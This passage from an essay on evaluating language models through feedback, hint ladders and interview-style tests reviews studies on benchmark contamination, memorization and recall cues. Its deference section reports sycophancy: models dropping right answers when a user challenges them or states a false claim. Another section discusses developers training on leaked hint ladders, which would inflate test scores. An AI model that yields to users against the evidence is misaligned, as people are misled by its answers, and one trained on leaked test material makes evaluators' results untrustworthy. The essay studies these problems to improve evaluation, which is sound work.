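Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tried to remove that excuse by making the feedback as good as they could. A solver model attempted a problem, received feedback if it was wrong, and tried again, for up to ten rounds. All its earlier attempts and the feedback on them stayed in the prompt. There were three levels of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
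- an explanation by the solver model itself, written with access to the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, written with the same access

A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]" wherever it appeared in the feedback. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, exams in many subjects, graduate-level science and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

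Better feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then progress slowed sharply. All the models ended below their target accuracy, the score an ideal model would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Even the best were 15 to 25 points short on the AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, the science test. The AIME has only 30 problems, so that gap is five to eight problems.

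The altered multiplication task was the hardest. Models had to treat numbers such as 69837 and 17635 as base 16, where the digits run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F. No model got above 20% after ten rounds, although the filter hid only the final sum. On ordinary multiplication, where the filter also hid the intermediate products, both versions of Claude came close to 100%. This looks like the changed-rule retest, because the models handled the familiar rule but not the unfamiliar one. But they may have understood base 16 and made a mistake somewhere in a long calculation, as models often do. The feedback on this task was also less reliable, which lowered the target, but the models still missed it.

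Scores after feedback are hard to interpret. GPQA questions, for example, have four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would get everything right by the fourth attempt. Maverick's 96.5% with full explanations therefore doesn't prove that it understood them. Its score of about 86% when told only that it was wrong is more surprising, because it means the model didn't consistently rule out rejected answers. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

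### Why the models stopped improving

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two Claude versions never solved by cause of failure. On four of the tasks, it attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to resistance, meaning that the solver had clear and accurate feedback but didn't use it. Human annotators checked a sample of its labels and agreed with 96% of them.

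Some of these labels seem harsh. In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback is to look for the cereal that first triggered the revolution. It includes no evidence against wheat, and Scout gives the same answer. A pupil who believed it was wheat would do the same. If many cases are like this one, the target accuracy is too high and the models resisted feedback less than the results suggest.

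Models may resist feedback because they are overconfident. To test this, Jiang and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that the model gave to each token of its first answer. On five-digit multiplication, confidence had no significant correlation with accuracy after feedback. On other tasks, confident first answers were more often right, but confidence poorly predicted how much the model would improve. These results are evidence against a simple version of the explanation, but the model could still be overconfident at the one step that went wrong, since most of the tokens in the average are routine.

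The researchers also tested whether models resist correction on subjects that appeared often in their training data. They compared Llama 3.3's improvement on trivia questions with the number of Wikipedia page views for the people and things involved, and found no consistent pattern. The models didn't get stuck on the same questions, either. Of the ordinary multiplication problems that at least one of the three Llama models never solved, fewer than 1% went unsolved by all three.

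To force variety, Jiang and colleagues had two of the Llama models write 25 answers in each round, threw out any final answer the model had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose somewhat but stayed below the target. Because this method eliminates repeated answers for the model, the higher scores are weak evidence of how well it uses feedback.

### Newer evidence on feedback

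These solver models are from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with the leading models of late 2026, which are far stronger. Newer studies find some of the same problems, though several use small models.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) separates the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts in four kinds of reasoning task. Repeated attempts explained a large share of the gains. A model's feedback to itself added little more, but feedback from the best outside teachers added substantially. Differences between students mattered more than differences between teachers, which suits dynamic assessment because its scores need to depend mainly on the learner.

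Failed attempts left in the prompt may be part of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that send commands to other software. After seeing a command fail, along with its error message, the models wrote the same command again on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of this effect came from having the command in the transcript, and the effect appeared even when a neutral message replaced the error. A hint ladder that keeps wrong answers in the conversation may therefore prompt the model to repeat them. The evaluator can check this by giving the same hint in a new conversation without the failed attempts.

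Feedback can also lead a model to undo something it had got right. *Seq@K* (2026) reports revisions that addressed every point in the feedback but broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. *Feedback Friction* can't measure these new errors because it counts a problem as solved for good once the model gets it right.

Results are more encouraging when the feedback identifies a specific mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by swapping one programming library for another. Models revised the answers with or without feedback. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback, 89.7% when told there was a problem, 92.8% when told what the problem was, and 95.6% when told how to fix it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed under half without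 feedback and about 80% when told how to fix them.

In this case, each more explicit level of feedback helped more on average. But the fullest feedback nearly gives away the answer, because a model told which library to use only has to make the change. Even that feedback accounts for only about nine points of the final 95.6%, because Gemini fixed so many errors without help.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that real users' complaints also helped, raising Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89%. This figure is less certain because the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human judgement. They also asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between revisions made with and without feedback, in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the problem. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose correctly 55% of the time on planted errors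 and 34% of the time on real complaints. Evaluators should therefore check whether the particular mistake is gone rather than ask a model which answer is better overall.

### An interviewer that knows the solution

Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, built a test that works more like a human examiner. An interviewer model receives a reference solution, the candidate model's program and any errors from running it. It then gives hints, which the candidate uses to rewrite the program. The researchers instruct the interviewer to give the smallest hint that would help, focus on one specific fault, and deal with earlier steps first.

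The 55 tasks each consist of several requirements, some of which depend on others. In one task, the program has to load a collection of tweets, clean them, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy. The score gives credit for a requirement only if the program also meets the ones it directly depends on:

score = requirements met with their prerequisites also met / all requirements

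With GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer, guidance raised o4-mini's average from about 51% to 59%, the highest final score of the five candidates. GPT-4.1 mini itself fell from about 55% to 46% as a candidate, and GPT-3.5 fell from 35% to 7%. Experts rated a sample of 100 hints 4.3 out of 5 on average, so the hints weren't obviously bad. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 mini has trouble using feedback over several turns. GPT-3.5 often failed to write out the complete program again after a hint, so much of its drop was probably unrelated to whether it understood.

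The gains are hard to interpret as well. The models improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment. One hint gave the exact name of a dataset, the configuration to use and the function that loads it. A model can't work out such a name by reasoning, so the hint supplied a missing fact. Because later steps depend on loading the data, that one fact could also restore credit for several requirements. The comparison didn't include models revising their programs without hints, so some of o4-mini's eight-point gain may come from having another try.

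### Taking the hints away

The opposite approach is to start with the hints and remove them. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, collected 23,777 puzzles from a website where people set riddles, ciphers and logic problems for each other. About a fifth come with hints from the person who set the puzzle. The researchers ran two recent models on a set of 255 puzzles, once with the hints and once without:

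| | Puzzles | With hints | Without hints | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all hinted puzzles | 38 | 55.3% | 44.7% | −10.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two or more hints | 17 | 64.7% | 41.2% | −23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all hinted puzzles | 40 | 50.0% | 35.0% | −15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, two or more hints | 19 | 47.4% | 21.1% | −26.3 |

Recent models do seem to benefit from hints, and nearly all of the loss without them was on puzzles that had several. But GPT-6.1 Sol lost only a net four puzzles and Claude Opus 5.5 a net six, and some of that could be noise. Among the puzzles that never had hints, whose prompts were identical in both runs, about one in ten changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At that rate, chance would flip about four of the hinted puzzles, giving a net change with a standard deviation of about two. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss is then about two standard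 deviations and Claude's about three, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

People probably add hints when nobody is solving their puzzle, so puzzles with several hints differ from the others in more than the number of hints. The results therefore don't show that one hint is useless and two are valuable. Sharma and colleagues removed all of a puzzle's hints together. Removing them one at a time would show what each contributes.

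Many of these puzzles have also been online for years with their accepted answers, so a hint might remind the model of the answer without helping it reason. The full collection includes 37 hinted puzzles posted after April 2026, when GPT-6.1 Sol's training data ends. Researchers could repeat the test on those puzzles, which the model can't have memorized.

### Four ways to succeed after a hint

When a model gives the right answer after a hint, recall is one of at least four possible explanations. Suppose the shop question has four options, a model chooses $80, and the examiner replies, "25% of what?" The model then changes its answer to $75.

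| Explanation | What happened | Control that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the idea | The model saw that the cut applies to $100 | An isomorph with no further hints |
| Recall | The wording brought back a stored answer | The same hint on the published question and on new isomorphs |
| Elimination | The model dropped $80 and tried another option | "That's wrong, try again", with no hint |
| Deference | The model changed its answer because the examiner seemed to disagree | The same challenge after right answers, and a confident but false hint |

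If the model used the idea, it should solve isomorphs without another hint, including ones on which the likely shortcuts fail.

To test for recall, the evaluator compares how much the hint raises the success rate on the published question and on new isomorphs of similar difficulty. If the hint helps only with the published question, it is probably reminding the model of an answer it has stored. A more direct test replaces the hint with a cue without mathematics, such as the name of the exam where the question appeared. Unlike an ordinary placebo hint, this cue is meant to help a model that has stored the answer.

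Elimination is the easiest problem to deal with. On a four-option question, a model that has had one answer rejected and picks at random from the other three is right a third of the time, and after three rejections only the right answer is left. Any model that keeps track of what it has tried is therefore guaranteed to succeed within three hints. Asking for a number instead of a choice removes most of this advantage, and the retry arm measures what remains.

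### Deference to the examiner

Deference needs more care because models are known to adopt a user's view against the evidence, which researchers call sycophancy. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. When a user challenged a right answer, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time, but they reached the right answer only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time when the user challenged a wrong one in the same way.

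An ordinary hint ladder hides this deference because the examiner challenges only wrong answers. Under that rule, a model that starts with 60% of its answers right and reacts like the Qwen model would rise to 65%. If the examiner challenged every answer, its score would fall to 40%, because the model would abandon right answers worth about 25 points and correct wrong ones worth 5.

Larger models also change their answers when challenged, but less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while false claims from the user changed 15 to 34%. "Are you sure?" contains no information about the problem, so the 4 to 11% figure shows roughly how often a hint with no content changes an answer.

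A model's response depends on the examiner's wording, including whether it names an answer. In tests on short factual questions, *Not One Belief* (2026) found that almost all of a user's influence came from the answer the user stated, and very little from the disagreement itself. Disagreeing without stating an answer made models abandon right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. This makes sense for factual questions, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't find it by thinking again.

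On other questions, thinking again can help. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of a challenge depends on how much the model may write before it answers. When models had room to reason, even an uninformative challenge could lead them to find their own mistakes. An evaluator should therefore allow the same length of reply in every arm, with enough room for the model to rework the problem.

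A model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user, and a single rate of changed answers mixes the two. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated them in about 760,000 replayed conversations with eleven leading models. They ran each conversation with and without the user's challenge, so the difference measures the challenge's effect. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any work. The models that resisted a flat contradiction weren't reliably the ones that resisted a vague challenge, so testing with one wording isn't enough.

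*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines two kinds of change that an evaluator can turn into separate scores:

- unsupported yielding = right answers that become wrong after a challenge with no new information / all answers that were right at first
- rational updating = wrong answers that become right after relevant evidence / all answers that were wrong at first

A model that uses hints well should score low on yielding and high on updating. An evaluation should report the two scores together, because training a model to stand its ground can also make it ignore good evidence. Such a model would seem firm when challenged but would need every hint on the ladder.

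As another check, the examiner might give the false hint in the table, "A 25% rise and a 25% cut cancel out," as confidently as a real one. If the model then moves to $80 about as often as it moves to $75 after the real hint, it is following the examiner and not the mathematics. The false hint has to be a mathematical error, because a new rule for the shop could make $80 the right answer.

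## Does interactive testing reduce the effects of contamination?

A hint can trigger a memorized answer only if the training data contained that answer or something close to it. The data may have included the exact question, a paraphrase of it, the method for solving it, the hints, or the lesson. A remedy for one of these forms of contamination may not work for another.

### What can leak

| In the training data | New questions | Follow-up questions | Teaching in the prompt |
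|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question | Help | Help if they need a new answer | Helps if the retest uses new questions |
| Paraphrases of it | Help if the answer changes | Help if they need a new answer | Helps if the retest uses new questions |
| The solution method | Don't help | Help a little | Helps if the lesson contains a new rule |
| The hint ladder | Help if the hints are new too | Help if the examiner makes them up during the test | Doesn't help if the lesson repeats the hints |
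| The lesson | Don't help | Don't help | Helps if the evaluator invents a new lesson |

If the shop question has leaked, changing its numbers makes the memorized answer of $75 wrong. Moving the same calculation to a bookshop may not be enough, because a model that has seen several rewordings can recognize another. Asking the model why it multiplied by 0.75 gives limited protection, because it may recite a leaked solution. A new question is better, such as what percentage cut would bring the $100 price back to $80.

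Changing the numbers in a question doesn't help if the model learned the method in training, because the method still works. It is debatable whether this counts as contamination, since a pupil who learned percentages from a textbook hasn't cheated. But prior knowledge makes it unclear whether a lesson taught the model anything new, as in TeachBench. Teaching an invented rule avoids this problem, which is the best reason to teach during a test instead of only asking new questions.

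A leaked hint ladder is worse than a leaked lesson because it is written for one problem and ends with the answer. A model trained on the ladder for the shop question could respond to the hint "25% of what?" by reproducing the answer from the last hint.

### Asking about the answer

The most direct evidence on follow-up questions comes from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *KIEval*. They began with a multiple-choice question from an existing benchmark. After the model answered, GPT-4 asked it up to five rounds of questions about the same subject, each taking account of the previous reply. GPT-4 also graded every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and could end the conversation early if a reply was empty, off topic or made up. The overall score is a weighted average:

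score = Σ(sᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−i/n)

Here sᵢ is the grade in round i and n is the number of rounds. With five rounds, the first counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. KIEval is interactive, but the examiner gives no help, so it isn't dynamic assessment.

Yu and colleagues then deliberately contaminated models. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B on the same ordinary conversations, and also trained two of them on the test set of ARC-Challenge, a collection of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3. They added the test set to one copy's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and to the other's fine-tuning.

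| Copy | Accuracy on the benchmark | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Test set in fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Test set in pre-training | 76.8% | 51.2 |

The contaminated copies did best on the benchmark but worst in conversation. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a test set memorizes answers but gains no knowledge it can use elsewhere.

However, if the contaminated copies had merely stored some answers, their dialogue scores should have stayed near 66. The scores fell by 10 and 15 points, so the extra training must have damaged something else in the models. Of the five grades, accuracy fell least and conciseness fell most, from 71 to 49 in the copy with the test set in pre-training. The contaminated copies were also worse at predicting the text of other ARC questions, which had not leaked. Their average prediction errors were 4.05 and 3.88, compared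 with 3.12 for the clean copy. The experiment shows that the stored answers did not help in the dialogue, but it does not show that a dialogue can detect them, because a more lightly contaminated model might still converse normally and might then get a normal score.

A large gap between a model's benchmark score and its dialogue score could still be a warning sign of contamination. Yi-6B, a small model, had a higher average accuracy than GPT-3.5 on five benchmarks (75.4% against 72.1%) but a much lower dialogue score (74.3 against 92.1). Yu and colleagues suspect contamination, but a small model may know many facts and still be poor at discussing them.

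The scores also depend on which model does the grading. GPT-4 gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B a score of 74.4, while Claude 3 Opus gave it 91.0 for the same kind of conversation. That difference is larger than the effect of contamination. But the two graders ranked the three models they both scored in the same order, and GPT-4's overall scores correlated 0.81 with those of three human raters, who were members of the research team.

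Yu and colleagues' biggest omission was not giving the three copies of Llama a new science test for comparison. Without one, nobody knows whether five rounds of conversation reduced the effects of contamination more than a single unfamiliar question would have.

### Rewriting the question

*LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) came closer to dynamic assessment. GPT-4o, acting as the interviewer, rewrote benchmark questions, gave feedback on wrong answers without revealing the right ones, and asked follow-up questions. In mathematics, rewriting usually meant replacing a number with an unknown. For example, a cake that needs 1.5 cups of flour became one that needs y cups.

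All six models interviewed on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, scored higher after feedback. GPT-4o, which was also tested as a candidate, rose from 44% to 64% after two rounds of feedback, and DeepSeek-Math rose from 9% to 35%. There was no comparison arm in which models retried without feedback.

To test whether interactive testing reduces the effects of contamination, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned seven copies of each of two small models, OLMoE and Zephyr. They trained three copies of each model on only clean mathematics problems and four on the MATH test set, alone or mixed with other material. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

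| Copies | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, clean | 7–10% | 5–6% |
| OLMoE, contaminated | 56–84% | 8–15% |
| Zephyr, clean | 6–10% | 1–4% |
| Zephyr, contaminated | 19–64% | 8–17% |

Rewriting the questions removed about nine-tenths of the average advantage that contaminated copies of OLMoE had over clean ones, and about three-quarters of the advantage for Zephyr. This is strong evidence that rewriting reduces the effects of contamination, but it doesn't show whether interviewing does, because the scores come from one answer to each rewritten question, before any feedback or follow-up. The contaminated copies probably kept some advantage because the rewritten questions were still close to the originals. For example, a model that remembers the solution to the cake problem may only have to replace 1.5 with y.

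Kim and colleagues followed correct answers with questions asking the model to justify its steps, partly to catch memorized solutions. On MATH, the six ordinary models answered between 82% and 99% of these follow-ups correctly. The researchers did not give these follow-ups to the deliberately contaminated copies, although that would have been the most informative test of them.

The interviewer also made mistakes. The researchers checked at least 100 examples of each job for each of three interviewers and counted how many were sound:

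| Interviewer | Rewriting | Feedback | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 73.5% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 58.1% | 62% |

Every interviewer was less reliable at giving feedback than at its other tasks, and dynamic assessment depends most on feedback. About one in seven of GPT-4o's comments was faulty. It sometimes criticized correct steps, repeated the same comment from turn to turn, or insisted on the reference solution when another method also worked. Its mistakes tended to cluster in the same conversations, so the share of conversations with no faulty feedback was only 4 percentage points lower after three turns than after one. Newer interviewers would probably do better, but errors in a tenth of the rewritten questions are enough to make an uncontaminated model look as if it had memorized the originals.

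### When a hint brings back an answer

Hints can make the effects of contamination worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave models only the beginning of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They counted how often a model reproduced the missing part word for word, and how often it then answered correctly. They did the same with LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the models' training.

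| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes LiveMathBench | Llama 3.1 8B completes MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39.2% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0% | 3.8% |
| 80% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 5% | 17.8% |

In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given part of a problem that asked how many integers above 1 met a condition, but the condition was cut off. The model supplied the missing condition, which was about powers of 2, and solved the problem correctly. When given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 2% of LiveMathBench, and Llama correctly answered 2.4% of MATH-500. General skill at mathematics can't explain such a difference, because a model can't solve a problem without knowing what it asks.

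Accuracy rose by 23 points between the first and last rows, although the model received no mathematical explanation. The extra words worked as a recall cue, and a hint worded like the original problem or its published solution could do the same. The point about hints is an inference, because Wu and colleagues showed the models only pieces of the problem. No published study seems to have run a hint ladder on questions a model is known to have memorized.

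The same results cast doubt on using a drop in score to identify contaminated models. When Kim and colleagues rewrote MATH questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by a third, from 45% to 30%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell by over two-fifths, from 22% to 13%, even though it had memorized far less of the benchmark. The two teams may have used different versions of these models, but harder wording and stricter grading of the models' working probably lowered both scores, so an evaluator can't treat the drop as a measure of memorization.

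Recall can also look like learning when the teaching phase is further training. Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded attempts at a problem. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500. On RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced a steady improvement. Wu and colleagues think the random rewards taught the model the expected answer format, which let it retrieve stored answers. An evaluator who used MATH-500 for both pretest and retest would have recorded a gain even though the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct.

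### Using recall cues to detect contamination

An invented example shows how a hint that cues recall distorts hint counts. Model E has memorized the published questions but rarely retrieves the answers without help, and model F has never seen the questions. The figures are success rates.

| Hints given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E, published questions | 12% | 55% | 70% | 85% |
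| Model E, new isomorphs | 10% | 15% | 30% | 70% |
| Model F, published questions | 10% | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| Model F, new isomorphs | 10% | 20% | 35% | 70% |

On the published questions, E passes one half after one hint and F after three, so E seems to learn faster. On new isomorphs, both need three hints.

The comparison that tests for recall after a hint can therefore double as a contamination detector:

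recall effect = (published with hint − published without) − (new with hint − new without)

With one hint, E's score rises from 12% to 55% on the published questions and from 10% to 15% on the new ones, so its recall effect is (55 − 12) − (15 − 10), or 38 percentage points. F's is zero. With 200 questions in each set and one answer per question, the 95% interval for E runs from roughly 27 to 49 points. E's unaided scores would not have revealed this effect, because 12% and 10% are too close to distinguish. If E had scored 60% unaided on the published questions and 10% on the new ones, that gap would have been enough to detect recall without spending money on hints.

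This detector might also find leaks that a common method misses. That method checks how easily a model predicts the text of a benchmark question. In the KIEval experiment, it scored 0.89 when the test set had leaked into pre-training, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.54 when the test set had leaked into fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning trains the model only on the short answer, which barely changes how well it predicts the rest of the text. A recall cue tests for the answer directly and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but nobody appears to have tried it on a model with leaked fine-tuning data.

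The new isomorphs are essential because a model can reproduce text that it never memorized. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted much of it anyway, so less of that recital depends on memory. Their measure compares the model's prediction error on a text with the lowest error it reaches when that text is left out of training:

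memorization = (lowest error without the text − error with it) / lowest error without the text

If the errors are 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. Retraining a model without each text takes a lot of compute, so Ghosh and colleagues instead used unseen texts of similar difficulty, much as an evaluator would use isomorphs.

Without such a baseline, detectors can give very different results. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a search for matching text found contamination in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice benchmark. A second probe, which hid one option and asked six models to guess it, flagged 72.5% on average. The models may have guessed some of those options from patterns in how people write wrong answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models guessed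 correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, but suggests that patterns help them guess some of the new options too.

A test that finds no contamination doesn't prove that a model is clean. In tests for *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, three leading models saw the first 35% of a question and had to continue it. They usually didn't try to continue it faithfully, and adding the exam's name and year didn't clearly help. The models may not have memorized the questions, or their developers may simply have trained them to answer users rather than continue their text.

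### Hint ladders as training data

Interactive tests also expose more material than static ones. The company running an online model receives only the questions in a static test, but with a hint ladder it also receives the corrections, and the last step may be the full solution. If another company's model acts as the interviewer, that company receives the reference answer too. Whether any of this enters a later model's training data depends on the companies' terms and on whether the evaluator publishes the conversations.

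A small amount of leaked material can spoil a test of this kind. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 80 examples made from the questions in MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and GPT-4's answers to them. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, while its KIEval score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. Leaking 80 hint ladders might similarly spoil a dynamic assessment.

Hint ladders are also convenient for training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail, so developers sometimes add part of the solution to the prompt. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-Context GRPO* that a model's success on hard MATH problems rose from 9.1% with no help to 79.0% with the full solution in the prompt. They cite an earlier method that uses tiered hints, much like a hint ladder.

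The difficulty is that the model may learn to depend on the help. Off-Context GRPO therefore gives less credit to successes that the model would have been unlikely to reach alone. On average, a success counts in proportion to:

credit factor = p / q

Here p is the chance of success without the hint and q is the chance with it. If the hint raises the success rate from 9.1% to 79.0%, the factor is about 0.12, so a hinted success gets roughly an eighth of the usual credit. If the hint barely changes the chance of success, the factor is close to 1. On standard mathematics benchmarks, models trained with this method scored an average of 3.9 percentage points higher than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

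Agrawal and colleagues point out that other methods train the model to succeed when the hint is present. A developer who used such a method on a leaked ladder of hints would be training the model on exactly what graduated prompts measure. Off-Context GRPO would instead make the model more likely to solve the problems without any hint. Either way, the model would need fewer hints on those problems, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the number of hints whether the model had improved at the subject.

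There seems to be no documented case of a developer training on the hint ladders of a dynamic assessment, perhaps because few such tests exist for models. An evaluator can reduce the risk by leaving out hints that give the answer away, keeping the ladder private and replacing it after use. To check for contamination later, the evaluator can also write two equivalent ladders for each problem and keep one unused. If a new model needs clearly fewer hints with the used ladder than with the unused one, it has probably seen the used one.

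### Changing old questions and writing new ones

Most of the protection against contamination so far has come from changing the question, which doesn't require a conversation. Even rewording can reveal some dependence on familiar text. In the MMLU audit, rewording 100 questions to refer to things indirectly lowered six models' scores by an average of 7 points overall, and by almost 20 points in law and in ethics. Those two subjects also had many contaminated questions, though indirect wording may simply be more confusing in subjects where small distinctions matter.

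A stronger alteration makes the original answer wrong, as in the changed-rule retest but without a lesson. *LastingBench* (2025) describes questions rewritten to contradict the originals. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the rewritten questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

Altering a question can also make it harder, and evaluators may mistake the resulting drop in accuracy for a sign of memorization. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed GSM8K problems to use longer numbers, decimals or base 2. OLMo 2 13B's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. But when they gave the model just the equations from the solutions, with no word problem to recognize, the same changes lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 39.3%. Harder arithmetic could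 therefore account for most of the original drop.

The researchers also looked for contamination by common patterns instead of whole questions. OLMo's training data is public, so they could check whether the model favoured words or numbers that often follow the preceding text in that data. In one error, the model miscounted a fruit in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5 times", a sequence that began with a common phrase. Up to 67% of the wrong words and numbers they examined fitted this explanation best. This correlation doesn't prove that the common phrases caused the mistakes, but it does suggest that a model can get a new question wrong because parts of the solution resemble common text in its training data.

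New questions are the most reliable way to avoid stored answers. A computer can generate endless arithmetic questions, as Wu and colleagues did, but in other subjects people need to write and check them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,575 prompts that should be easy for people and kept 544 after checking. Of these, they published 112 and kept the other 432 private. The prompts come in families of one original and three close variants.

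Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt. If c of them are right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. If one of the six answers is wrong, the result falls to a third (5/15). Multiplying the results for the four prompts in a family gives the chance of getting all 16 answers right. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

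Repeating a prompt and testing variants of it reveal different faults. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed, and the rest came from prompts that it failed only sometimes. A single variant can also be unusually hard. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three prompts accounted for 11 in total.

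All four prompts in each family were new, yet among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on exactly one prompt. A model that solves a published question but fails one isomorph therefore may not have memorized anything. Evaluators need several isomorphs to detect memorization, and should check that other models don't all fail the same one.

*Humanity's First Exam* probably overstates how unreliable models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one model in a panel had already answered incorrectly. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with contamination. But in 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored what had changed. An evaluator can find these errors without teaching the model or talking to it.

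### What the interaction has to add

Kim and colleagues estimated the cost of several methods at the same prices. Grading one answer cost about 1 cent, one of their interviews 7 cents, and a KIEval conversation 13.5 cents. For the price of one KIEval conversation, an evaluator could grade 13 answers to new questions. These figures exclude the cost of writing the questions, which may be the larger expense in a specialist subject. Evaluators who use a hint ladder also have to write and check it.

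Follow-up questions are most appealing when new questions are scarce, because an examiner can start from an old benchmark. But the examiner has to know the subject. Yu and colleagues used only questions that GPT-4, their examiner, could answer. This restriction makes a method a poor choice for testing a model stronger than the examiner.

The interactive part of a test justifies its cost only if it adds validity beyond what new questions provide. It might do this by bringing a contaminated model's score closer to what the model would have scored if nothing had leaked, or by identifying contaminated models that the new questions miss. Either comparison should give both methods the same budget.

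Researchers could answer this question by comparing copies of one model. They would leave one copy clean and contaminate the others with exact questions, paraphrases, worked methods or hint ladders. Every copy would then take a test of new questions, the same test with extra attempts, and the same test with hints or follow-ups. The best of these tests would be the one on which the contaminated copies scored most like the clean one, provided the contamination hadn't changed their real ability. A further test on private tasks could check whether it had.

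Kim and colleagues ran part of this experiment by testing contaminated copies on rewritten questions without interaction, and Yu and colleagues tested interaction without new questions. No published study appears to have combined the two, so there is no direct evidence yet that interaction reduces the effects of contamination more than new questions do at the same cost.
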